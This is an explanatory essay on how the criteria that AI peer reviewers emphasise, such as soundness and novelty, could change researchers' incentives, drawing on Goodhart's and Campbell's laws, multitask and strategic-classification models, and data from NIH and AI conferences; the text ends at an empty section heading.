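# How the criteria AI reviewers emphasise could change what scientists work on

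## Review criteria and how their weights become incentives

In peer review, researchers evaluate the work of others who study similar subjects. Journals and conferences use it to choose which papers to publish, and funding agencies use it to choose which proposals to fund. Publication decisions also affect hiring, promotion and later grants, as Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues note in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. Reviewers judge the work on a handful of criteria, such as whether the evidence holds up, how new the work is, how much it matters and how clear the writing is. A scientist who learns that one criterion counts for more than the others has a reason to spend more effort on it. If new reviewers, whether people or AI systems, apply the criteria differently, scientists may in time do different work.

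Language models already do some of this reviewing. A model may write the whole evaluation (an AI reviewer), or a person may use a model for part of the work and submit the result (an AI-assisted review). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey had used AI tools while reviewing. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to every paper that reached its reviewers.

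### Who judges a paper

At a journal, an editor reads the submission first. According to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, by the publisher Springer Nature, editors at the Nature Portfolio journals turn away papers whose claims lack robust support and send the rest to specialists, typically two or three, who advise them before they decide. PLOS ONE's *Journal Information* describes a similar process for that journal, which covers more than two hundred subject areas. A member of the editorial board runs the review and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions.

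Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on fixed deadlines. At ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, each reviewer reads the paper, lists its strong and weak points and recommends acceptance or rejection. The authors reply and may revise the paper. The reviewers then update their reviews and send a final recommendation to the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

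At another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), area chairs must secure at least three good reviews per paper. The organisers ask them to rely on the content of the reviews, not just average scores. Senior area chairs even out standards between area chairs and discuss the proposed decisions with the program chairs. In *Refining the Review Cycle*, the organisers of NeurIPS, a third such conference, told their area chairs that the way they synthesise reviews "largely determines our program". A reviewer's preferences therefore affect the decision only through someone else's reading of the review.

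### Who judges a grant proposal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, usually reviews proposals in two stages, which its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes. In the first, at least three members of a panel write critiques of a proposal and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel normally discusses about the better half of its proposals. Every member then scores the "overall impact" of each proposal discussed, and NIH averages those scores. In the second stage, NIH staff consider the scores and critiques alongside their institute's priorities and draw up a funding plan. An advisory council also considers the proposals, and the director of the institute or center makes the final choice.

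NIH panels are now discussing fewer proposals. When NIH issued *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), it had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round, and it told most panels to discuss only 30–35% of theirs. Proposals in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, so most of their scientific evaluation comes from the three assigned reviewers' critiques.

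### What the criteria mean

ICML's 2026 reviewer instructions set out fairly standard criteria. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6.

Soundness is whether the methods and evidence support the claims, such as whether the proofs are correct or the experiments test what the authors say they test. ICML tells reviewers to judge it separately from impact, so a modest paper can be sound, and an exciting idea has to meet the same technical standard as any other. Originality, which many other venues call novelty, is how far the work departs from what people already knew or did. A new insight into an old method also counts. Significance is whether the problem matters and whether others are likely to build on the result. Presentation, or clarity, covers the writing and structure, and at ICML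 also how well the authors relate their work to earlier papers.

Funders need some extra criteria because the work has not been done yet. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which applies to most research project grant applications due since January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and one for its rigor and feasibility. They judge the applicants' expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, a change NIH made to reduce the influence of reputation.

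The same ideas appear under different labels, and some venues leave one out.

| Criterion | ICML | NeurIPS | NIH | PLOS ONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Soundness | Quality | Rigor, scored together with feasibility | Required |
| Novelty | Originality | Originality | Innovation, scored as part of importance | Excluded |
| Significance | Significance | Significance | Significance, scored as part of importance | Excluded |
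| Clarity | Presentation | Clarity | No separate criterion | Required |

### Three senses of "weight"

People who discuss what reviewers value often run together three different quantities.

The *stated weight* of a criterion is the importance that written rules or instructions give it. Sometimes it is very clear, as in the PLOS ONE editors' guide, where the instruction "DO NOT consider novelty" gives novelty a stated weight of zero. More often the rules are loose. NeurIPS uses one form for all papers but holds negative results to a higher standard of originality and significance, and it makes correctness the primary test of quality for theory papers. NIH has no formula for combining the separate scores into the overall one, and a proposal can do well without being strong on every criterion. ICML has no formula either, but it asks reviewers to explain at the end how they weighed the criteria.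 Loose rules leave much of the weighting to the reviewer, whether human or AI.

*Emphasis* is how much of a review's text is about a criterion. Anyone with a pile of reviews can measure it by counting sentences.

A criterion's *effective weight* is how much the score or decision changes when the work's real quality on that criterion changes and everything else stays the same. It determines how much reviewing rewards or penalises a researcher for doing different work.

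A criterion's stated weight, the emphasis it gets in reviews and its effective weight on scores can all differ. Suppose a conference asks its reviewers to treat soundness and novelty as equally important. One reviewer writes ten sentences about each paper, six of them on novelty and one on soundness. Two of the papers are equally sound, important and clear, but one contains a new result and the other repeats a result from five years ago under a new name. The reviewer does not recognise the old result, praises both papers for their new ideas and gives each a 5 out of 6. Emphasis on novelty is 60%, but its effective weight is zero because real originality made no difference to the score. If the same reviewer lowers a paper's score from 5 to 2 after finding a gap in its main proof, soundness has a large effective weight even though it gets only one sentence in the review.

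A criterion's effective weight is roughly $v \times r$, where $v$ is how much the score rises when the reviewer's impression of that criterion rises by one point, and $r$ is how much that impression rises when real quality on the criterion rises by one point. The reviewer in the example may have a high $v$ for novelty, but their $r$ for it is zero. For human reviewers, $r$ can be low even on soundness, which nearly every venue asks them to check. In one experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, investigators planted eight weaknesses in the design and analysis of a manuscript, and reviewers caught two on average.

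A reviewer's impressions can also depend on things other than quality. If a reviewer sees a paper as more novel whenever its authors say their method is new, authors gain by saying so, whether or not it is true. Counting sentences in AI and human reviews therefore gives weak evidence about incentives. Much better evidence comes from changing a paper's quality on one criterion, holding the rest fixed, and recording what happens to the score.

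### Leniency is a different matter

AI reviewers can also be more generous than human reviewers. Verma and co-workers had six OpenAI models, all now superseded, review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference using the organisers' guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers and the other two accepted about two-thirds, while the real conference accepted fewer than a quarter.

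That gap is large, but we cannot tell from acceptance rates alone whether the models weighted the criteria differently. For example, two papers might be scored from 1 to 4 on soundness and novelty. Paper P gets 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, and paper Q gets the reverse. The table gives their overall scores under four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Paper P | Paper Q |
|---|---|---|
| 70% soundness, 30% novelty | 3.4 | 2.6 |
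| Same weights, half a point more generous | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 30% soundness, 70% novelty | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 70% soundness, 30% novelty, 1.5 points more generous, capped at 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the conference has one place to fill, the first two reviewers give it to P and the third gives it to Q, so only the third changes which kind of work wins. Leniency still matters where a venue accepts everything above a fixed bar. With a bar of 3, the mildly generous reviewer lets both papers in. When generosity raises scores to the top of the scale, as in the last row, they no longer rank the papers. This is score compression, the bunching of scores until they no longer separate strong work from weak. It weakens the reward for quality on every criterion at once, rather than shifting the reward towards one of them.

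### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The worry that people will tailor their work to the measure used to judge them is much older than language models. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track.

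Campbell's examples came from policing, schools and war, but the closest to peer review is Soviet industry. A nail factory would make its largest nails when planners judged it by the total weight of its output, and its smallest when they judged it by the number of items. In an American experiment, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to particular test questions. They raised the scores without teaching the subject, much as an author might reword an abstract without changing the research.

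Goodhart's law came from monetary policy. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls a 1975 conference in Sydney on the breakdown of statistical relationships that central banks had used to set monetary targets. The relationships had failed worst for the quantities the banks chose as targets. Goodhart remarked, in what he calls a throwaway line, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name more broadly, for cases where people push so hard on a useful metric that pushing further does no good or does harm.

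Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap. Goodhart's law is about the measure, so a review score that could once be used to tell good papers from bad may stop being useful for that after authors learn how to raise it. Campbell's law also covers the activity being measured, which here is the research itself.

Neither law is strong evidence about peer review. Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal". Reviewers also judge a paper on several criteria at once, which should make a review harder to game than a count of nails. Campbell shared the common assumption that using several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem, though he acknowledged that at least one other scholar doubted it. The laws also don't specify how large the effect would be, or its direction when one set of weights replaces another.

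### The chain from AI reviews to the direction of a field

For AI reviewing to redirect a field through incentives, five things have to happen in turn.

1. **AI evaluators weight the criteria differently from human reviewers.** Several studies find that AI reviewers stress soundness, but stress in the text is emphasis, and the incentive depends on effective weight.
2. **The difference changes decisions.** People stand between the review and the outcome and can discount what they read. AAAI left ratings and recommendations out of its AI reviews, and ICML bars area chairs from using generative AI in their work at all.
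3. **Researchers notice.** Authors see their own reviews, and ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers. The signal is noisy, though. Agreement between journal reviewers averages about 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to a study that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite, so an author with three reviews can easily mistake luck for a new standard. Grant applicants may soon have less to go on: in August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing the overall impact score and to give only a broad category, although applicants would still get the critiques and the scores on separate criteria.
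4. **They change their presentation, their methods or their questions.** The costs differ enormously. Rewriting an introduction can take an afternoon and adding a control experiment can take months, while moving to a new question may mean new equipment, new collaborators and years of learning. A researcher who can satisfy a reviewer with the rewrite has little reason to do more.
5. **The field's mix of work changes.** Enough researchers have to move the same way, and they have to change what they study or how they study it. If they all only reword their abstracts, the field will read differently and the science will be much the same.

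The mix of research can also shift without any researcher adapting, through a shorter route that skips the third and fourth steps. If decisions change, some kinds of work get published and funded more often, and the people who do that work are more likely to stay in science.

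## Theory of how one researcher responds to a change in weights

If AI reviewing changes which papers succeed, and researchers know it, they may change their work in response. Economists and computer scientists have models of this choice. The models show which way effort moves and what makes the shift large or small, but they do not measure how real researchers behave.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but sees only imperfect measures of the results. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with each measure. The worker adds effort to each task until the bonus for a little more is no longer worth the extra effort.

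When a worker has several tasks, the trouble of doing one depends on what else the worker is doing. Tasks that compete for the same hours are substitutes, so a bigger bonus for one pulls effort away from the other. Tasks are complements when work on one makes the other easier, so a bonus for either raises effort on both. If the tasks are independent, a bonus for one doesn't change effort on the other.

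In one of their cases, a homeowner hiring a contractor can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor does not mind how to divide effort between the two, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality would shift all of it to finishing on time. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a flat fee. A journal cannot reward all papers equally in the same way, because it has to choose between them somehow.

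In peer review, a criterion's effective weight corresponds to the bonus. Soundness and novelty can be complements, since a more careful experiment sometimes reveals something new. More often they are substitutes, because time spent on control experiments can't be spent on a new idea. A venue can therefore weaken the incentive for novelty by rewarding soundness more, even if it treats novelty the same as before.

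### A worked example

A researcher has one unit of effort to spend on a paper. A share $e$ goes into soundness and the rest into novelty. Both have diminishing returns: quality on each criterion is the square root of the effort spent on it. If $w$ is the effective weight of soundness, the paper's score is

$$S = w\sqrt{e} + (1-w)\sqrt{1-e}$$

The score is highest when the last bit of effort would add the same amount on either criterion, which means

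$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{e}} = \frac{1-w}{2\sqrt{1-e}}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{e}{1-e} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^2$$

The effort ratio is the square of the weight ratio, so effort shifts more than the weights do. Weights of 50/50 give 50/50 effort, 60/40 in favour of soundness gives about 69/31, and 70/30 gives about 84/16. At 70/30, the paper's soundness is 30% higher than under an even split, and its novelty is 44% lower.

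Suppose human reviewers weight rigor and novelty 50/50 and AI reviewers weight them 70/30. These figures are invented, but their direction matches *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, a 2025 comparison in which AI reviews stressed empirical rigor and human reviews stressed novelty and clarity. If AI supplies a quarter of the judgment, the blended weights are 55/45, and the researcher splits effort about 60/40. The novelty of the work then falls by about 10%.

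The researcher also has little to gain from making that adjustment. Someone who ignores the AI and keeps an even split scores 0.707, and the best possible score is 0.711, a difference of half a percent. If the AI were the only judge, the best possible score would be almost 8% higher than the score for an even split.

An AI reviewer could effectively weight soundness and novelty 70/30 even if it valued them equally. This would happen if its impression of novelty responded only three-sevenths as strongly to real quality as its impression of soundness did.

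The blend also assumes that AI scores vary as much as human scores. If score compression halves every difference between papers' AI scores, the blended weights are only about 53/47 and effort is split about 56/44.

### What makes the response larger or smaller

The table shows how the researcher would divide effort between soundness and novelty under assumptions about returns other than the square-root rule.

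| Returns to effort | Weights 55/45 | Weights 60/40 | Weights 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeply diminishing (quality = effort$^{1/4}$) | 57/43 | 63/37 | 76/24 |
| Square root (effort$^{1/2}$) | 60/40 | 69/31 | 84/16 |
| Mildly diminishing (effort$^{3/4}$) | 69/31 | 84/16 | 97/3 |
| Constant (quality = effort) | 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

With constant returns, every hour spent on a criterion is as productive as the last, so the researcher puts all their effort into whichever criterion counts for more. Changing the weights from 50/50 to 51/49 is then enough to shift all of that effort, and a further change to 70/30 has no effect. Diminishing returns seem more realistic, at least for soundness, since the tenth control experiment usually rules out less than the first.

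Most venues also have an acceptance cut-off, and a paper gains nothing from far exceeding it. *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (Ellison, 2002) models journals with such a cut-off. Authors first spend some of their time on the paper's main idea. After referees have judged the idea, authors can spend the rest on other kinds of quality, such as robustness checks, extensions and clearer writing. The paper is accepted only if a weighted sum of the idea's quality and these other kinds of quality reaches the cut-off.

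In one of Ellison's numerical cases, the two kinds of quality count equally and the journal has room for 30% of papers. Authors spend about 83% of their time on the idea, whose quality then ranges from 0 to 0.83. Authors with ideas below 0.48 give up. Those with ideas between 0.48 and 0.68 spend all their remaining time on revisions and may still be rejected, while those with ideas above 0.68 revise just enough to be sure of acceptance. If the journal puts less weight on ideas, authors move time from ideas to revisions. When ideas count for only 20%, every author revises as much as possible, because no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance.

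Schools provide some evidence on how people respond to cut-offs. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after officials began judging them by how many pupils reached a set standard. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Researchers whose papers fall far below or far above a cut-off may similarly have little reason to respond to new weights.

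Noisy reviews weaken the incentive to do good work of any kind. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2025) models papers as either good or weak, and the reward for effort as proportional to the gap between their acceptance rates. An author with a productivity of 10 in the model's units writes a good paper 88% of the time if that gap is 80 percentage points, and 75% of the time if it is 40. If the gap shrinks to 10 points, the author makes no effort.

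Researchers may also be unsure what the weights are. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who do not fully understand the rule used to judge them. In the worked example, a researcher who thinks weights of 50/50 and 55/45 are equally likely would split effort about 55/45 rather than 60/40. Slow feedback has a similar effect. Someone planning a three-year project has to guess what reviewers will reward when it ends. By then, the venue may have replaced its AI reviewer, and the reviewers may also have adapted to authors, as they do in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

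Many researchers care about the work itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so they do some work even for a flat wage. But their contractor has no preference between the two tasks, so even a tiny bonus can redirect all of the contractor's effort. A researcher who likes new ideas for their own sake shifts effort less readily. Suppose the researcher personally values soundness and novelty equally, and cares about that preference as much as about the score. An AI judge with 70/30 weights would then have the effect of a 60/40 judge, and the researcher would split effort 69/31 instead of 84/16.

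The worked example also leaves out risk, and novel projects probably fail more often. Gross and Bergstrom (2023), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that the scientific community sees results but not effort, so it can't tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the scientist was lazy. Rewards strong enough to make people work therefore punish failure, which pushes scientists towards safe projects. Their model gives each scientist only one study, so it may overstate the problem for people who can spread their risk across several. If the argument is right, though, extra weight on soundness would make already cautious researchers more cautious.

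### Improving the work or improving its appearance

So far, we have assumed that the researcher can raise the score only by doing better work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features that result from these actions and combines those features into a score. Different actions can raise the same feature.

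In their example, a course has a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 points to each mark if the student studies, but 3 points to only one mark if the student cheats or copies. Cheating or copying is then the fastest way to raise either mark alone. The teacher can still get the student to study by giving the two marks similar weights, because studying counts towards both.

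The same numbers can describe a paper. Real work, such as a well-designed experiment on a fresh question, adds 2 points to how sound the paper looks and 2 to how novel it looks. Rewriting the methods section in more rigorous-sounding language adds 3 points to apparent soundness only, and bolder claims of originality add 3 to apparent novelty only. With constant returns, each unit of effort adds this much to the overall score:

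| Weights (soundness/novelty) | Real work | Rigorous-sounding text | Bolder claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 55/45 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 70/30 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

When the weights are 70/30, the researcher abandons the real work and rewrites the methods section instead, so the venue gets less soundness despite giving it more weight. When the weights are blended to 55/45, the researcher carries on as before.

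Sometimes no set of weights will get a researcher to do the real work. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this is true of any scoring rule that rewards better features if people can match the results of real work with less effort by faking each feature separately. If they cannot, some weighted sum of the features will get them to do the real work. In the example, matching one unit of real work takes two-thirds of a unit of rewriting and two-thirds of a unit of bolder claims, which is more than one unit in total, so suitable weights exist. But language models reduce the effort that rewriting takes. If a unit of either kind of faking added 5 points instead of 3, matching one unit of real work would take only 0.8 units in total, and no weights would get the researcher to do it.

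Appearance also pays more when reviewers check less. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a researcher who splits one unit of effort between work that would survive careful checking and work that only looks good. Reviewers verify a paper with probability $q$ and otherwise go by appearances. If $f(e)$ is the payoff from real effort $e$, and $\gamma$ is how much a unit of effort on appearance pays when nobody checks, the researcher chooses $e$ so that

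$$f'(e) = (1-q)\gamma$$

For example, if $f(e) = 2e - e^2$ and $\gamma = 2.5$, real effort is 0.75 when reviewers check 80% of papers, about 0.38 when they check half, and zero when they check 20%.

This kind of collapse is what You and colleagues call the "default structural destiny" of peer review as AI increases the number of claims to check. That is too strong, because real effort reaches zero only if the marginal return on the first bit of effort is finite. With square-root returns, effort would shrink but never disappear. They also assume that the capacity for checking stays fixed. An AI reviewer that tests proofs and code would raise $q$ and so increase the reward for real work, though one whose scores depend on rigorous-sounding text would not.

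In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) finds that authors polish their papers less when more reviewers submit AI-written reports without reading the paper. Polish here means effort that improves a paper's presentation but not its quality. This effort is wasted because authors compete by polishing, but the journal accepts the same number of papers regardless. The decline in polish follows from treating the AI-written reports as pure noise. If polish raises an AI's score, however, authors could have more reason to polish.

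A cut-off can also lead researchers to make their work look better instead of improving it. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the cut-off prefer manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, to improvement, which is reliable but takes a lot of effort. A very low cut-off does not solve this. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), where people face repeated tests, those facing a low cut-off improve a little at most and fake the rest.

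### When a change of weights has no effect

Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that if a venue multiplies every weight by the same number, the best way to divide effort stays the same. This assumes authors have a fixed amount of effort to spend on papers. If they could use the time for something else, they might put less effort into papers.

Behaviour also stays the same when one action is best under both the old and new weights, as real work was at 50/50 and 55/45. Nor does it change when a researcher has already put all their effort into soundness and its weight rises further. A researcher whose paper would clearly pass or clearly fail under either set of weights has no reason to change it.

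AI reviewing may also stop affecting decisions once authors have adapted to it. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Garicano that authors will run the AI tool before they submit, so that the AI referee "will find nothing new". In the paper's model, this is exactly right only if authors fix everything the tool finds. The AI's criteria would then no longer separate one paper from another, and acceptance would depend on human reviewers' weights. Authors would still have changed their papers, but they would gain nothing by changing them further.

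Even when a different topic would be rewarded more, switching to it may cost a researcher too much. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated these costs from scientists' responses to NIH grant competitions for work on particular topics. The competitions typically offered $2–3 million. According to Myers's 2019 account, a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. Winners moved towards the topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than the money on offer.

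Those figures are for changing topics. A modest change in weights could still affect how researchers carry out a study without affecting which study they choose.

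## Studies of what human reviewers reward

Few real reviewers seem to weight soundness and novelty equally, as the human reviewers in the last section's worked example did. At NIH, soundness has counted for several times as much as novelty, while reviewers at ICLR care most about a paper's contribution, which covers both novelty and significance. An AI reviewer that stresses soundness would therefore be a bigger change at ICLR than at NIH.

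### Criterion scores at NIH

Before NIH's 2025 reform, its reviewers scored each proposal on significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment. Approach covers the methods and research plan, so it is the closest of the five to soundness. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covers 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013 for R01 grants, NIH's main type of research grant. Panels discussed 71,651 of them and gave each an overall impact score from 10 (best) to 90. The table shows what was associated with a one-point improvement on each criterion, with the other four unchanged.

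| Criterion | Improvement in overall score | Odds of funding multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Significance | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Innovation | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Investigators | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Environment | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Approach mattered more than five times as much as innovation for the overall score. Together, the five criteria explained about 75% of the variation in overall scores, and adding details about the applicant and institution raised that by only one percentage point. The *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, which covers a grant for early-career scientists, found a similar pattern. The research plan correlated most strongly with the overall score, at 0.78, and environment least strongly, at 0.49.

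These coefficients estimate $v$, the effect of a reviewer's impression on the score. They don't show $r$, which is whether a better research plan gets a better approach score. The estimates of $v$ are also imperfect, because the criterion scores and the overall score come from the same panels. A reviewer who dislikes a proposal may mark down its approach to justify a poor overall score. The criterion scores also correlate with each other, at 0.55 to 0.75. Eblen and colleagues attribute this to strong proposals being strong on every criterion, but a general impression that influences every score would produce the same pattern.

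Novelty can also worsen a proposal's approach score. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, cites a survey in which 288 reviewers for an NIH award meant for innovative work associated the most innovative projects with unproven or difficult methods. If a bolder idea improved a proposal's innovation score by one point but worsened its approach score by 0.2, the overall score would get slightly worse under Eblen and colleagues' coefficients. Making a proposal more novel could therefore leave its overall score unchanged or make it worse, even though innovation has a positive coefficient.

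NIH's 2025 framework merged significance and innovation into a single score for importance, so researchers can no longer use NIH's scores to estimate the effect of innovation alone. If reviewers combine the new scores as they did the old ones, rigor will still outweigh importance by about 1.6 to 1 (7.6 against 3.4 for significance plus 1.4 for innovation). Dropping the scores for investigators and environment may change little on average, since they had the smallest independent effects, but reviewers could still give a proposal a better score for its methods because the investigator is famous.

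### Private weights and shared weights

Lee calls combining separate criteria into one overall rating "commensuration". Reviewers weight the criteria differently even when they have identical instructions, so a paper's outcome depends partly on who reviews it. This is one form of what Lee calls "commensuration bias".

The organisers of AAAI's 2013 conference wanted exciting but imperfect papers to beat safe, solid ones, so they told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and did not score 1 on any. Many reviewers ignored the rule. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, point out that the rule would have favoured a very clearly written paper that was below average on everything else.

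Their alternative is to learn a shared rule from the reviews. They assume only that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion should not get a lower recommendation. Among all the rules $f$ that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to the recommendations that reviewers actually gave:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_{i}\sum_{a} |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|$$

Here $x_{ia}$ is the set of criterion scores that reviewer $i$ gave paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ is the reviewer's overall recommendation. When reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores and differ only in how they combine them, the rule gives the median recommendation. If three reviewers recommend 4, 5 and 9, the result is 5. It stays at 5 if the third reviewer exaggerates the 9 to a 10, whereas the average would rise from 6 to 6.3.

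Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a rule that resists exaggeration in this way, matches the reviewers when they are unanimous, and never ranks a paper below one with worse recommendations. They proved that, within a broad family of ways to measure closeness, only the one above gives a rule with all three properties. The proof covers an idealised case in which every reviewer reads every paper. Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, find a trade-off between some of these properties and capturing what most reviewers agree on.

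Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference. Technical quality and significance had strong effects, roughly proportional to their scores, while writing and relevance mattered only when they were very bad or excellent. The team then re-scored every review with the shared rule and accepted as many papers as had actually been accepted in the dataset. The new list overlapped with the real one by 79.2%, so about a fifth of the accepted papers would have been rejected. Differences in how reviewers weighted the criteria may not explain the whole gap, because the real decisions were not based on scores alone.

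Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, used a similar approach on a much larger set of 75,859 reviews from ICLR's 2026 conference. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criterion scores' power to predict the overall rating, followed by soundness and then presentation. The typical review differed from the shared rule by about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Kitch and Shah estimate that 16% of decisions would change if every review followed the shared rule. That estimate assumes that ICLR accepts papers solely by average rating. Reviewers may also have good reasons to depart from the rule.

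*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) also found that reviewers' overall ratings rise much more with their scores for contribution than with their scores for presentation. It compares reviewers of the same ICLR paper, so differences in quality between papers cannot affect the result. The rise in overall rating associated with an extra point for presentation was only 37–41% as large as the rise associated with an extra point for contribution.

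Kitch and Shah also found that a criterion counts for more when a paper scores well on the others. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall score when the other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. Greater novelty therefore does little to raise the overall score of a paper that reviewers consider unsound.

This changes the predictions of the worked example, which added soundness and novelty. If reviewers instead multiply them, giving a score of $s^{w}n^{1-w}$ for soundness $s$ and novelty $n$, the best share of effort for soundness is $w$. An AI judge with 70/30 weights would then lead scientists to split their effort 70/30 rather than 84/16.

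### The penalty for high novelty

The studies so far start from the scores reviewers gave, so they can't show how reviewers respond to novelty itself. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) came closer to showing this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They helped a US medical school run a real grant competition on an endocrine-related disease and recruited 142 of its researchers, from inside and outside that field, as evaluators. They randomly assigned each evaluator 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Each proposal had one author and set out an idea in a standard format. Evaluators did not know who the authors or the other evaluators were, and authors did not know who the evaluators were.

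Funders normally choose reviewers to suit the proposal, which makes it hard to separate the reviewer's effect from the proposal's. Boudreau and colleagues avoided this problem by studying evaluators who were assigned to proposals at random. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of 1.1 points on a 10-point scale between the nearest and most distant evaluators. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. The researchers suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws.

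Novelty had an effect of similar size. Boudreau and colleagues defined it as departure from existing research, so it did not depend on how new a proposal seemed to its evaluators. Scores rose with novelty at first but fell for the most novel proposals. A single figure therefore can't capture the human weight on novelty, which was apparently positive for ordinary proposals and negative for very unusual ones. An applicant who knew this would aim for something moderately new.

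The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal while leaving everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues checked for other differences between novel and familiar proposals, and favour the explanation that evaluators misjudge ideas from outside the established way of thinking. But they could not rule out that highly novel projects have worse prospects. Their study also covered only one competition at one institution.

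Scientists show a similar preference outside formal review. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 preprint authors rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the authors' own papers. They favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones. If researchers also prefer familiar ideas for their own work, a reviewer that rewarded novelty more would have to overcome that preference as well as their incentives.

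### Emphasis and outcomes in an Austrian programme

A funder's reviewers can emphasise different things at different stages. The Austrian Science Fund's Emerging Fields programme, which seeks original, paradigm-shifting research, received 45 applications in its first call and funded five. An international jury of 16 experts first reviewed three-page outlines. At least three outside reviewers then assessed each shortlisted applicant's full proposal, and those still in contention presented to the jury.

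Kolarz and Machado (2025), in *Inside the Funding Process*, used GPT-4 to analyse 87 reviews of outlines and 53 reviews of full proposals. GPT-4 ranked four topics by how many words the reviewer spent on them in each review, from 3 for the most to 0 for the least, and classified whether the reviewer was positive about each topic. The table gives the average ranks for three topics, and how much more often reviewers were positive about successful applications than unsuccessful ones.

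| Topic | Rank, outlines | Rank, full proposals | Gap in positive reviews, outlines | Gap in positive reviews, full proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.26 | 1.25 | 38 points | 40 points |
| Scientific quality | 0.61 | 2.19 | 43 points | 38 points |
| Risk and feasibility | 1.69 | 1.46 | 28 points | 45 points |

Reviewers wrote most about novelty in the outlines and most about scientific quality in the full proposals, as the fund intended. Kolarz and Machado conclude that the first stage filters for novelty and the second for quality, but the gaps between winners and losers support this less clearly. At the outline stage, scientific quality separated winners from losers at least as well as novelty did, although reviewers wrote little about it. At the second stage, the largest gap was in risk and feasibility. With so few reviews, differences of a few points may be chance, but they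 give no reason to think that the topic reviewers wrote most about decided the outcome.

The shift in emphasis could have several causes. The second stage had different reviewers, they had much more detail to read, and the least novel applications may already have been rejected.

Word counts can mislead for conference reviews too. According to *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), fewer than half of individual reviews mention significance, even though it is one of the main criteria.

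### How stable human weights are

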